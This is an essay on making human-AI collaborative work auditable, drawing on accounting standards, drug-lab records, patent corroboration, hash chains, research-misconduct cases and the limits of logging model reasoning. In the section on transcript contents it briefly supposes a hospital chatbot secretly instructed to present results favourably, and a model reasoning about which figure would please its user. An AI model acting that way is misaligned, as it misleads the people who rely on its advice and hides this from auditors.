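# Can transcripts and stated reasons make human and AI work auditable?

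## What an audit of human and AI work has to establish

Work is auditable if an outsider can check how it came about. Audits are most familiar from company accounts, but auditors now also examine hospitals, schools and software. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually against standards fixed in advance.

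The same need arises when a person and an AI write a report, a program or a mathematical proof together. A reader who sees only the finished product cannot tell which parts came from the person, or why she chose one method over another. One proposal is to keep the full transcript of their exchange and have them state their reasons.

Versions of the proposal are already in use. In *First Proof* (2026), a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on unpublished research problems, the organisers Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues wrote that participants should ideally share "a complete transcript of their interaction with an AI system". *Stay traceable*, guidance from the publisher Frontiers, advises researchers to log their prompts, model versions and dates so that the work stays auditable. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes experiments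 that a team ran with AI agents (systems that take many steps with tools and little human input). It concludes that auditing the messages between people and agents "reveals individual contributions and decision provenance", and counts about half of all decisions as incorporating another participant's input.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts at once. In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) expect software to do most of the checking at this volume, and argue that someone must record which contributions came from humans and which from the AI.

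Work is auditable when its makers have recorded it well enough for a competent outsider to check who did what, and for what reasons, without relying on the makers' word.

### The experienced-auditor test

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US body that inspects the firms auditing public companies, provides a practical test of this property in its documentation standard, *AS 1215*. An audit firm must keep papers that let "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" understand which procedures the team performed, what evidence it obtained and what conclusions it reached. That auditor must also be able to determine who did the work, who reviewed it and when. The amended version that takes effect on 15 December 2026 does not change the test.

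The Board adapted the test from the US General Accounting Office, whose auditors had long reviewed government audits they had not taken part in. The appendix to PCAOB's *AS 1215* reports that some commenters thought only a partner with years of experience could follow all the work. The Board decided that the reviewer needed only a reasonable understanding of auditing and to have studied the company's industry and its accounting issues. For work done with an AI system, the equivalent reviewer would know the subject and where such systems tend to go wrong.

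Under the standard, if papers are missing, the firm must produce other persuasive evidence that it did the work. An oral explanation alone is not enough, though it may clarify written evidence. Initials on a checklist generally should not be the only record. The papers must also include significant information that contradicts the final conclusion, which whoever prepares them has most reason to leave out.

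The standard differs from the transcript proposal in that the Board does not ask auditors to record every conversation or interim conclusion. Commenters had warned that doing so would add volume without adding quality. Working papers are selected and arranged so that a reader can get from the evidence to the conclusion. A transcript may contain everything the stranger needs and still fail the test, because it isn't arranged this way and nobody has marked the message at which the person made up her mind. But it does keep awkward exchanges that the author of a working paper might have left out.

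### Four questions that come apart

An auditor of work done by a human and an AI together may want to know what happened, who contributed what, why they made the choices they did, and whether the result is sound. The auditor may be able to answer one of these questions well but not another.

One clear example from mathematics is the proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value, which can be checked without knowing who all its contributors are. The value is the largest number of steps that a five-state, two-symbol Turing machine (a very simple idealised computer) can run from a blank tape before it stops. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is 47,176,870. The proof works through 181,385,789 machines in Coq, a program that checks every logical step. A contributor known only as mxdys released it in 2024, building on two years of other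 people's work, and some of the other collaborators are also anonymous. Their anonymity doesn't weaken the result, because anyone who trusts Coq need only read a 121-line file to see that the theorem is the intended one. Independent Coq experts did this and confirmed it, according to the project's announcement, bbchallenge's *BB(5) = 47,176,870* (2024). The project credits its contributors under their pseudonyms, so readers can learn a good deal about who did what without learning who mxdys is.

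Even a perfect checker can determine only whether the statement it received is sound. Eigner and colleagues tested their software on the claim that the largest value of x·e^(−x) for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, about 0.3679, so the claim is false as an exact value but true as a rounded one. The software refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one. Only the person making the claim can decide which reading is intended, so an auditor sometimes has to know what that person meant before checking whether the claim is correct.

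Well-documented work can also reach a doubtful conclusion. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026) design a record for accountants who work with AI systems, and warn that "an auditable process can still produce poor judgments". In their made-up loan file, an exposure of 1,000,000, a 3% chance of default and a 40% loss on default multiply to 12,000. The file contains the calculation and its inputs, but these don't justify booking 12,000 as the bank's loss allowance, because nobody has established, among other things, that the forward-looking scenarios were adequate.

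Reproducibility is a separate property, which means that someone else can repeat the work and get the same result. AI systems often answer the same prompt differently, so an auditor may have a complete record of a conversation that nobody can reproduce. *Stay traceable* therefore replaces exact repetition with a requirement for enough documentation that another person can understand the process, the reasons and the checks. Successful repetition also shows little about whether the judgment behind the work was sound. Eigner and colleagues note that when two statistics packages agree, the computation is right for the given data and plan, but the plan may still be the wrong analysis.

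People also confuse auditability with explanation. An explanation makes it possible to understand how a system works. Verma and colleagues define auditability as the capacity for independent evaluation, whether or not the system is explainable. For example, an inspector can establish which model version answered which prompt even if nobody understands why the model produced those words.

Accountability concerns who is responsible for a result, and that party need not have done the work. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, explains that most publishers refuse to list AI tools as authors because a tool cannot take responsibility. The post also discusses a paper on a problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The paper's only listed author is "OpenAI", which identifies a responsible company but no individual contributor. In a statement quoted in *Quick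 clarification on authorship*, an AI developer took responsibility for the correctness of a set of proofs but credited the mathematical arguments to its system. Readers of that statement can tell who is responsible for any errors but learn little about how the proofs were produced.

### What goes into a transcript

Before the user types anything, the provider or the company running the application gives the model system instructions, which the user usually can't see. The user then writes a prompt. Many models produce reasoning text before they answer, which providers show in full, summarise or hide. If the task requires it, the model makes a tool call, which is a request for the surrounding software to run code, search the web or open a file. The software returns the result to the model as text. The model then produces its output. When the user sends another prompt, the cycle repeats, and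 the model works from the conversation so far.

An auditor receives all this as a sequence of labelled blocks. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), a study of automated auditors, uses one block per message, labelled with the role of whoever produced it, and writes out the tool calls. The researchers included the reasoning text as useful evidence, although an outside observer of a real deployment would not see it.

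Such a log records much more of the AI's work than of the human's. Taufer, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data*, describe two users who each consult an assistant a dozen times and leave nearly identical transcripts. One asks after each error, changes the code and reruns it successfully, while the other pastes in the answers without attempting anything in between. A lack of recorded interactions is just as hard to interpret. In their course data, covering 35 students and four assignments, 37 of the 140 student-assignment pairs had no recorded interactions. The researchers had to look at the code the students had run to tell which of them were managing alone and which were stuck.

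A stated rationale, the reason a person or an AI system gives for a choice, can fill part of this gap. It can cover a phone call, a professional habit or a decision to ignore the AI's advice, which may not appear in the chat. But a rationale is only a claim, and so is a summary written by the AI system. *Stay traceable* supplies ready-made prompts for two such summaries, an end-of-session record and a draft disclosure. An auditor who has these still needs the transcript. People also disagree about whether an AI system's rationale should count as evidence of accountability at all.

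### An invented example: the waiting-times report

In an invented case, an analyst writes a report on hospital waiting times with an AI system and attaches a declaration: "AI used for editing; 2019 baseline chosen as the last normal year". In her figures, the average wait was 60 days in 2017, 64 in 2018, 71 in 2019 and 58 in the latest year, with no usable data between 2019 and the latest year. Early in the 40-message transcript, she asks which start year makes the improvement look largest. The AI system does the calculations and proposes 2019, which gives a fall of 18%, compared with 9% from 2018 and 3% from 2017. She leads the report with the 18% figure.

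The log shows an auditor much of what happened, including the request, the calculation, the proposal and their order. But it doesn't show whether the analyst had already discussed the baseline with her manager or put the same question to another system the day before.

The log also partly shows who contributed what. It contradicts "AI used for editing", since the system did part of the analysis and proposed 2019, the year on which the headline rests. How to divide the credit is less clear, because the analyst set the criterion that made 2019 the answer. *LLMography* (2026) describes a tool that turns conversations like this one into indicators of traceability and human oversight, with the caveat that the indicators derive from the available conversation. Eigner and colleagues count the turns at which either party corrected the other, but they refuse to compute an overall AI share and write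 that their counts "do not measure authorship".

Her reason is harder to establish. She may sincerely think 2019 is the right baseline because it was the last year before the pandemic. She may have asked her question to find out how exposed she was to a charge of cherry-picking. Or she may have wanted the big number and found the respectable reason afterwards. Each explanation fits the same two messages, and no log records her actual motive. An auditor can fairly conclude that the declaration omits a consideration the analyst had raised herself.

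Whether the 18% is a sound headline depends on facts outside the conversation. If 71 days was a one-off peak, most of the fall is a return to normal. If waits had been climbing for a decade, 2019 may be the fairest measure of what the hospitals faced, whatever the analyst's reason for choosing it. A rule like the PCAOB's on contradictory information would do more good than an inquiry into her motives, because she would have to keep the 9% and 3% results with the report and readers could judge the baseline for themselves.

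### The argument for transcripts and stated reasons

Written out in steps, the case for the proposal has five premises.

1. The log holds every exchange that shaped the work.
2. Nobody has altered the log or staged the conversation in it.
3. A reader can tell from the log who contributed what.
4. The stated reasons are honest and accurate.
5. Someone competent reads both the log and the reasons.

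Therefore the work is auditable.

The analyst could easily defeat this argument. She could ask a different chatbot on her phone about the start year, or delete the two messages. She could open a new conversation, ask only for the last normal year, and file that conversation instead. She could also do nothing and trust that nobody will read 40 turns.

The premises must be true, and the outsider must be able to verify them, because auditable work is work she can check without taking the maker's word. If nobody can show that a complete log is complete, she still has to rely on the analyst's assurance. Laboratory notebooks and tamper-evident logs are meant to remove that reliance.

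The premise that the stated reasons are honest fits the definition worst, because an auditor who assumes it is relying on the maker's word. An auditor can instead treat the reasons as claims to test by looking for corroboration, which is evidence from a source the maker does not control. Similarly, under the PCAOB rule, oral explanations may clarify written evidence but cannot replace it. For many audits, a weaker premise would be enough, namely that the stated reasons are specific enough to test. For example, "Chosen as the last normal year" is specific enough because a reader can compare it with the transcript and the data.

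First Proof shows how much checking can depend on who runs the work. Participants ran the AI systems themselves on the first batch of problems, and the organisers' paper, *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), lists the autonomy of those systems as "not verified". For the second batch, the organisers ran every test on their own cloud account and allowed no further interaction once a system had the problems. The paper lists autonomy in that batch as "near-guaranteed". The organisers also planned a separate, informal round for the public. They again asked for complete transcripts, to make the results easier to interpret, but said they would not formally verify autonomy in that round. They were confident about the second batch because they controlled the run. An auditor who picks up the waiting-times report after publication cannot control how the analysis was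 run, and has to work from the records the analyst kept.

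## What audit trails and laboratory notebooks can prove

The waiting-times analyst kept her own records, and she stands to lose if they show something awkward. Drug inspectors, patent courts and misconduct investigators have dealt with records like hers for decades. Their methods are good at showing that a record existed by a certain date and that nobody has changed it since. They are weaker at showing that the record was true and complete when it was written, and weaker still at showing the writer's reasons.

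### Record-keeping in drug laboratories

A drug manufacturer tests each batch before selling it, and an inspector who arrives months later depends heavily on the records. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects these records to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate (ALCOA). The FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) gives examples of the failures that these criteria are meant to prevent.

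Records are *attributable* if an inspector can connect each action to one person. When several technicians share a login, nobody can tell which of them changed a result, so the FDA accepts shared accounts only for viewing data.

*Legible* records stay readable for as long as the firm has to keep them. But a readable number can still be meaningless without its unit, as in the FDA's example of "23". The agency therefore wants firms to keep context, such as the time, the user and the instrument, with the data.

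*Contemporaneous* means that people record the work as they do it. Technicians are not allowed to write readings on scraps of paper, copy them into the notebook and throw the scraps away, because they could leave out a bad reading.

The firm must also keep the original record or a true copy, and for some instruments a printout does not count as either. A printout of an infrared spectrum, for example, cannot be reprocessed as the stored file can, and it may leave out the part of the spectrum where a contaminant would appear.

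A second person reviews records to keep them *accurate*. The FDA also prohibits "testing into compliance", or testing one sample after another until one passes. Every reading in such a series may be correct, but reporting only the last is deceptive. Firms must therefore also keep results that fail or look suspect. ALCOA has no letter for completeness, although the FDA's definition of data integrity includes it. Completeness may be the hardest requirement for a chat transcript to meet, since the analyst could put her question to five chatbots and file only the conversation she liked best.

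The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (21 CFR Part 11, 1997) requires "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" that independently record when operators create, modify or delete electronic records. Because the computer generates the trail, operators don't write or date the entries themselves. Changes must not obscure earlier entries, which prevents silent overwriting. The firm has to keep the trail for at least as long as the record, so it can't keep a result and discard its history.

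Part 11 also requires each signed record to show the signer's name, the time of signing and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship. Without the stated meaning, a manager could later say that she had only acknowledged receiving the document. The signature must also be linked to its record so that nobody can easily transfer it to another.

The manufacturer still runs the system that records its own conduct. The FDA partly addresses this by recommending that the people who can alter files and settings be independent of those responsible for the content. Inspectors may also examine and copy the electronic records.

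Part 11's audit-trail paragraph covers what operators did and when, but not why. The FDA guidance calls for reasons where someone might be hiding a bad result. A technician who reprocesses data from a chromatography run (a test that separates a sample into its components) should record a justification. A firm that excludes a test result needs a documented, scientifically sound reason, and the original result stays in the batch record. This is close to the proposal for transcripts and stated reasons, but here a reviewer can compare each reason with the data it was used to reprocess or exclude, because the two are kept together.

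These controls are expensive. The FDA has recorded objections that some readings of Part 11, including its audit-trail requirements, would raise costs well beyond expectations and discourage new technology without much benefit to public health. An analyst working alone with a chatbot has no quality unit to review her log and faces no inspections.

### Why inventors need corroboration

Until 2013, the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, not to the first to apply, as it does now. Rivals therefore argued about dates, including the date of conception, which is when an inventor forms a definite idea of the complete invention in her mind. An inventor who testifies that she had the idea in March may be lying or misremembering, and nobody else could know when she had it.

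US courts don't accept an inventor's testimony about this without corroboration. In *Medichem, S.A. v. Rolabo, S.L.* (2006), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears US patent cases, explained that this rule is meant to prevent fraud. The rule applies even to the most believable inventor, and one co-inventor's testimony can't corroborate another's.

Witnessed notebooks are a practical way to meet this rule. A colleague who is not an inventor reads each page, then signs and dates it as "read and understood". If a dispute arises years later, the colleague can confirm that the page existed on that date.

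The court in *Medichem* recalled an earlier case in which witnesses had signed an inventor's pages in this way. Their statements established that the pages existed by a certain date, but not that the experiments described on them had worked. This limit matters less for proving conception, because a dated page describing an idea is itself good evidence that someone had the idea. The court demands stronger corroboration for "reduction to practice", which means that the inventor had carried out the invention and found that it worked.

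*Medichem* shows that a company can produce many records and still fail to prove its case. Two companies claimed a process for making loratadine, an allergy drug. Rolabo had a filing date of 26 February 1997, so Medichem had to prove that it had made the process work before then. It claimed to have done so in the spring of 1996. It produced dated spectra from a test of the product, but these showed only that the inventors possessed loratadine, not how they had made it. The inventors' own notebooks had no witnesses. Medichem also produced the notebook of an employee, Lola Casas, who was not an inventor. But she had neither signed it nor testified about it, and one of the inventors said that she and Casas had sometimes written in each other's notebooks. The company had also admitted backdating other documents. The court held that all of this evidence together was not enough to prove that Medichem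 had made the process work before Rolabo's filing date.

Courts weigh the evidence as a whole and don't require a witness who watched the inventor work. An email's value as evidence depends heavily on where it has been. In a 2018 case, Apator's inventor offered emails and drawings that made sense only with his own testimony. IPWatchdog's *Unwitnessed E-mails and Drawings Cannot Corroborate Testimony of Conception* (2018) reports that the court called this a "catch-22 of corroboration" and gave the documents about as much value as an unwitnessed notebook.

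Emails did succeed as evidence in a 2025 case about a wound ointment, which Sterne Kessler's *Federal Circuit Issues First Decision on Litigated AIA Derivation Proceeding* summarises. Marc Selner and Bradley Burnam each claimed to have thought of heating two ingredients separately before mixing them. Burnam had described the idea in an email at 4:04 pm on 14 February 2014, but Selner showed that he had it by 12:55 pm that day. The court relied on the emails' content and timestamps, evidence that Burnam had received them, and a law clerk's account of how the emails were retrieved.

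The analyst could have edited an exported chat on her laptop, much as she could have edited an unwitnessed notebook. A copy that the AI provider sent directly to the auditor would be stronger evidence, because she could not have changed it.

### A hash chain with three entries

Numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to tamper with a laboratory notebook without leaving signs. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta opened *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991) with this example and proposed linking digital records in a comparable way. Their method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always produces the same string, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find a different text that produces the same string.

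In a hash chain, each hash is calculated from the new entry and the previous hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Suppose the analyst logs the three falls she calculated: 3% from 2017, 9% from 2018 and 18% from 2019. To keep the numbers small, let H(a, b) be the remainder when (31a + b)² is divided by 997, and start from h(0) = 1.

- h(1) = H(1, 3). This is the remainder of 34², or 159.
- h(2) = H(159, 9). This is the remainder of 4,938², or 215.
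- h(3) = H(215, 18). This is the remainder of 6,683², or 877.

She deposits 877 with someone outside her organisation. A month later she changes the 9% to 16% to make her headline look less dependent on the choice of 2019. That changes h(2) to 603 and h(3) to 983. An auditor who recalculates the chain from her file gets 983, compares it with the deposited 877 and knows something has changed.

With a function this small, she could search for another set of entries that also ends in 877. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, making that search infeasible.

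The protection depends on the outsider. If she lodged nothing, she could recalculate every hash after changing the entry and hand over a file with no visible fault. And even a lodged hash can't help with a log that was wrong from the start:

| What the analyst does | Entries in her file | Lodged hash | Recalculated hash | Does the check expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps an honest log | 3, 9, 18 | 877 | 877 | Nothing to expose |
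| Changes 9 to 16 after lodging | 3, 16, 18 | 877 | 983 | Yes |
| Changes 9 to 16, having lodged nothing | 3, 16, 18 | None | 983 | No |
| Writes 16 in the first place | 3, 16, 18 | 983 | 983 | No |
| Never logs the 2018 result | 3, 18 | 447 | 447 | No |

A conversation staged for the record would also pass. A lodged hash proves only that the entries existed by the time it was lodged, so she could have written all three that morning. Lodging a hash after every message would narrow the gap between writing and lodging, and make it harder to tidy up the log at the end of a project.

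Unlike a colleague who signs the page, an outsider who holds its hash learns nothing about the entries, so the analyst could lodge one without showing anyone confidential hospital data. But then nobody else has read the page, so nobody else can say later that it made sense at the time.

### Millikan's unpublished oil drops

The physicist Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by timing charged oil drops as they rose and fell between two metal plates. His 1913 paper gave results for 58 drops and described them as "not a selected group of drops" but all those he had experimented upon during 60 consecutive days. The historian Allan Franklin counted 107 drops in Millikan's surviving notebooks from the period that the published results cover. Millikan wrote "Publish this surely" next to one run and "Error high will not use" next to another from the same day.

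Taken at face value, the printed claim is false. Historians could establish this because Millikan kept records of the runs he rejected, as the FDA now requires drug firms to do. They still disagree about why he left those runs out.

Gerald Holton's *Subelectrons, Presuppositions, and the Millikan-Ehrenhaft Dispute* (1978) brought Millikan's notebooks to wide attention and connected his selection of runs to a scientific quarrel. The Viennese physicist Felix Ehrenhaft was reporting electric charges smaller than the electron's. Millikan was convinced that charge came in whole units, and in Holton's account this conviction helped him decide which runs to trust. Other writers later treated the episode as fraud.

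In *Millikan's Published and Unpublished Data on Oil Drops* (1981), Franklin recalculated the results and found that the excluded drops would have changed Millikan's value for the electron's charge very little, and that leaving them out mainly made the result look more precise. He thought Millikan had good experimental grounds for many of the exclusions, but not all.

David Goodstein went further in *In Defense of Robert Andrews Millikan* (2001). By his count, Millikan broke off about a quarter of the runs and published 58 of the roughly 75 he completed. Goodstein also argued that readers have taken the notorious sentence out of context, because it belongs to a discussion of a correction to Stokes's law, the formula for the drag on a falling drop. That may explain the sentence, but a reader of Millikan's paper would still get the wrong idea of how many drops he had measured.

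Millikan's notes are about as good as stated reasons get, because he wrote them at the time, for himself, without expecting an audit. But a careful experimenter who knew that a run had gone wrong could have written "Error high will not use", and so could someone discarding an answer he didn't like. Millikan himself may not have been able to tell which he was doing. Franklin's recalculation avoids this problem, since anyone with the rejected runs can work out how much the selection mattered without knowing what Millikan was thinking.

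### The Imanishi-Kari notebooks

Historians of the oil-drop experiment could assume that the notebooks were genuine, but investigators doubted those of the immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari. In 1986, she and several colleagues, including the Nobel laureate David Baltimore, published a paper in *Cell* on the immune system of mice. Margot O'Toole, a junior researcher in Imanishi-Kari's laboratory, came to believe that the data did not support it. The dispute reached Congress, and a House subcommittee brought in document examiners from the US Secret Service.

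The examiners concentrated on printed tapes from radiation counters, which Imanishi-Kari had attached to her notebook pages. They compared the tapes' paper, ink and print with those of tapes in other researchers' notebooks and concluded that some of hers did not fit the dates on the pages. The federal Office of Research Integrity agreed, and in 1994 it found her responsible for 19 counts of misconduct.

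In 1996 an appeals board of the Department of Health and Human Services rejected all 19 charges, holding that the office had not proved them by a preponderance of the evidence. It found the forensic comparisons much less conclusive than the investigators had. Misdated pages could also have an innocent explanation. Daniel Kevles recounts in *The Baltimore Case* (1998) that Imanishi-Kari often kept loose sheets and tapes and put them into notebooks later, so a page can carry the wrong date and still hold real data. The board did criticise all of the published paper's authors for its errors.

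Her notebooks were poor by the ALCOA criteria, since pages put together afterwards are not a contemporaneous record. But many honest scientists keep poor records, so this is weak evidence of fabrication. The tapes looked like stronger evidence because a machine had printed them, rather than a person composing them for a reader. However, the examiners needed a reliable set of dated tapes to compare them with, and no one had set out to keep one.

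It also mattered who had to prove what. Medichem had to prove its own claim, and it lost partly because its notebooks were a mess. Imanishi-Kari's notebooks were a mess too, but the government had to prove its charges against her, and she won. An auditor of AI-assisted work needs to make the same distinction. If an analyst's log has gaps, the auditor can fairly refuse to call the report auditable, but the gaps alone don't justify calling the analyst dishonest.

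### Spreadsheet metadata in the Gino case

Francesca Gino, a former Harvard Business School professor who studied dishonesty, co-wrote a 2012 paper whose first study reported that people cheat less when they sign a form at the top than at the bottom. In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023), Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, who write the blog Data Colada, examined the study's posted data. The participants' ID numbers ran almost perfectly in order within each experimental group, but eight rows were duplicated or out of sequence. Those rows showed a very large effect in the predicted direction.

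The bloggers then opened up the Excel file, which is a bundle of smaller files. One of these, calcChain, lists the order in which Excel calculates the formulas. The bloggers argued that when someone moves a row containing a formula, the row keeps its old place in this list. Participant 7 was in the group that signed at the bottom, but in calcChain that row came between the rows of participants 3 and 10, both in the control group, which signed nothing. The bloggers inferred that someone had moved participant 7 out of the control group by hand. They found similar signs that other rows had been moved, though one of the moves didn't change the participant's group, and they conceded that they might not fully understand that entry.

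In *Refutation of Data Colada Claims about the 2012 PNAS Paper*, Gino denied tampering and disputed the method. She pointed out that Excel can reorder calcChain to speed up its calculations, and that ordinary actions such as sorting can also change its order. Moving data by copy and paste leaves no sign in calcChain. By her count, 67 of the 101 rows had at least one entry out of order, and most of these were rows that nobody had called suspicious. Research assistants had run the study on paper sheets, which no longer exist, and she suggested that the assistants had entered some sheets in the wrong order.

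Her objections have some force. The calcChain file was worth examining because nobody had curated it to make the study look good. But Microsoft didn't design it as an audit trail, and it contains no user names or times. On its own, it supports an inference about what happened to the rows, and the strength of that inference depends on how Excel behaves in cases few people have tested.

Comparing the data with other copies requires less inference. During Harvard's investigation, a research assistant supplied an earlier file from the same study. According to Data Colada, many values in the published data were higher than in the assistant's file where the authors had predicted high values, and lower where they had predicted low ones. For a 2020 study, a forensic firm compared the posted data with the file in Gino's account at Qualtrics, an online survey company. *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals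 How A Dataset Was Altered* (Simmons, 2024) calls Gino's main explanation for the differences extremely implausible. Simmons is not a neutral witness, since Gino had sued him and his co-authors for defamation, but readers can check the comparison without trusting him. A second copy works much like a lodged hash but also shows which values changed. Neither identifies who changed them.

Gino also argued that she had no motive, because the study's results still held after she removed ten rows that she thought a consistent rule would flag. But in her own analysis, if she instead removes the eight rows that Data Colada flagged, the result for claimed expenses is no longer statistically significant, though the results for the other two measures of cheating still hold. A person can also alter data that already supported the result, perhaps to make the effect more striking, so the lack of an obvious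 motive is weak evidence against tampering.

In a later dispute, Harvard alleges that Gino fabricated a data file she presented in her defence. She announced in 2023 that she had found the correct file for one of the studies and that Harvard had used the wrong one. *Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) describes a report on the file by Julian Ackert, a forensic expert whom Harvard hired.

Excel recorded the spreadsheet's last save as 23 September 2023, but the laptop's operating system dated it 17 July 2010. Saving a spreadsheet updates both dates and copying it updates only the operating system's, so the operating system's date shouldn't be the older of the two. Ackert concluded that someone had set the operating system's date back by hand. A log on the laptop showed that the file came from a USB drive on 23 September 2023. Harvard's 2021 copy of the laptop contained a file with the same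 name in the same folder, but with different contents.

Anyone faking a file's history would have to make all of these traces consistent, and could not have altered the 2021 copy because Harvard held it. Poets&Quants (2025) reports that Gino denies the charges and has asked the court to dismiss Harvard's counterclaim over the file.

Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025. Chavez (2026) reports in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial* that a federal judge ruled against her in November 2026 on all eight claims in her lawsuit against Harvard. He found that Harvard's decision to sanction her had "a substantial contemporaneous evidentiary basis", but stressed that he was not deciding whether she had committed misconduct. Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026) report in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* that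 she has since asked him to reconsider his ruling on one claim, for breach of contract. The counterclaim over the disputed file is still pending.

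## What a full transcript contains and what it leaves out

A lodged hash would show that the waiting-times analyst had not altered her log, but not that she had logged everything. The argument for transcripts depends on the log containing every exchange that shaped the work. An exported chat is often incomplete, since it may omit text that the AI system received or produced during the session, and it omits whatever the analyst did elsewhere. A *full-interaction log* is more complete because it adds the instructions, tool calls, retrieved files, model version, times and abandoned sessions to the transcript.

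### What the user, the provider and an auditor can see

A model's answer depends on more than the prompt and the system instructions. The application may add passages from files or web pages, and *memory*, which is notes kept from the user's earlier conversations. The answer also depends on the exact model version and its *sampling settings*, which control how much chance affects the choice of words. In a typical chat application, the three parties can see roughly the following.

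| Layer | User | Provider | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Yes | Yes, for as long as it keeps them | If the user exports them |
| System instructions | Usually not | Yes | Only if the company that wrote them releases them |
| Memory | Sometimes, as a list or summary | Yes | Rarely, since exports may omit it |
| Retrieved files and pages | Often just names or links | The text that reached the model | Only if someone saved copies |
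| Tool calls and results | Some applications display them | Those that pass through its service | If the export includes them |
| Reasoning text | Often a summary or nothing | In full | At most what the user received |
| Model version | Often only a product name | Exact version | Whatever the user noted |
| Sampling settings | Usually not | Yes | Only if someone recorded them |

A missing layer can change the meaning of the layers an auditor has. Suppose the hospital runs its own chatbot and has instructed it to present the hospital's performance favourably. The analyst asks for a sensible start year and the system proposes 2019. The exported chat omits the instruction, so the proposal looks like disinterested advice, and the analyst may think it was. Similarly, if the system's memory includes her saying last month that her manager wanted a big number, today's transcript won't show that the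 session began with that information.

Even the model version can be impossible to find out. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial AI products that write medical notes and could not get a version identifier for any of them. They could only date the notes, some from June 2026 and the rest from August. Nobody outside the company can tell whether a product changed in between.

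A programmer who calls a model through its API, the interface for other software, can log much more than someone typing into a chat window, because she writes the system instructions, picks the model and controls which files it receives. She still can't log reasoning text that the provider doesn't release.

### Hidden and summarised reasoning

An auditor cannot check the original reasoning text of current Claude models for the reasons behind a choice, because no setting returns that text, according to Anthropic's documentation, *Thinking*. Customers can get a summary written by a different model. On newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, they get the summary only if they ask for it.

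Each response that includes reasoning also contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The customer's software sends this copy back with the next message so that the model can continue from where it left off. A customer who keeps complete logs may therefore have the full reasoning but be unable to read it, and an auditor would need Anthropic's help to decrypt it. Asking the model to write out its reasoning in the answer does not reliably solve this, because several of the newer models may refuse. Anthropic says that summarising the reasoning prevents misuse.

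OpenAI similarly does not expose its models' raw reasoning but will supply a summary on request, according to *Reasoning models*, its guide to GPT-5.5 and related models. Customers can always see how many tokens (short pieces of text) the model used for reasoning. In one sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens were reasoning, so the visible answer was about a seventh of what the model wrote. The hosting company Vercel documents the same summary option beside an example that uses the newer GPT-6 Astra.

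According to AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide to using Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but customers had to contact their account team to get it from the Claude 4 models.

A reader who has only a summary can't check it against the original. The summary may be accurate, and Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas. But if the waiting-times system had considered which figure would please the analyst, a summary might mention only that it had compared three start years. An auditor also can't tell from a summary whether the full text would have been a faithful explanation.

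### What happens outside the chat

Most of what a person does while working with an AI system never reaches the AI provider. She may read a book, ask a colleague, try another chatbot or spend a weekend thinking. Taufer and colleagues, who described the two students with nearly identical transcripts and very different habits, built a tool to record more of what the person does.

The Human–AI Interaction Description Language (HAIDL) is a format for storing each exchange together with its context. Each record contains the user's request, the state of her work at the time, the prompt the software sent, the answer, her feedback, the task, the model's details, and data about the record itself. Its developers added HAIDL to JupyterLab, a program for writing and running code in short blocks called cells. When a student asked for help, the tool saved the code she was working on and any error message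 it had produced. The developers then compared these records with the notebooks students handed in, which showed the cells they had run and whether the code had failed.

Students in the course made about 800 requests over the semester. The number of requests a student made barely indicated how they were doing. Its correlation with the number of cells that ran successfully was 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The kind of help students asked for changed between the first and last assignments. On the first, they most often asked what to do next, while on the last they mostly asked about errors and concepts.

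In 37 cases, a student had access to the assistant and never used it. The notebooks showed good progress in 23 of these cases and poor progress in 14. In another 26 cases, students used the assistant on assignments for which the study had not given them access. The log records that use, but only someone who knows the study's schedule can tell that it was unusual.

Ordinary logging tools don't collect this information. Taufer and colleagues compared HAIDL with three existing formats, including the OpenTelemetry conventions for recording calls to AI models. Those conventions cover the prompt, the response and the model's details, but not the state of the work that led to the request or what the user thought of the answer and did with it. Recording these things takes little computing time or storage. The tool added no more than 25 milliseconds to a request, and half of the records took up less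 than 5 kilobytes.

The study has weaknesses as evidence about people. The researchers counted a cell as successful if it ran without an error, even if its result was wrong, and they inferred the purpose of each request from the code and the messages. Their tool covered only one program, so a student who put the questions to a chatbot on his phone and typed in the answers would be among the 23 who seemed to be managing alone.

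For the waiting-times report, a similar tool could save the analyst's spreadsheet before and after each answer. An auditor might then see that she deleted the 3% and 9% results as soon as the 18% appeared. That would be much better evidence than the chat alone, but it would still leave out her conversation with her manager.

### Ten sessions and one published transcript

A person can also leave out entire sessions. Suppose an AI system solves a particular problem unaided in 10% of sessions. A mathematician runs ten sessions, each starting afresh, and publishes the best. Each session has a 90% chance of failing, so the chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. She therefore has a 65% chance of ending up with a transcript that shows the system succeeding unaided. For a success rate p and n sessions, the chance of at least one success is

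1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

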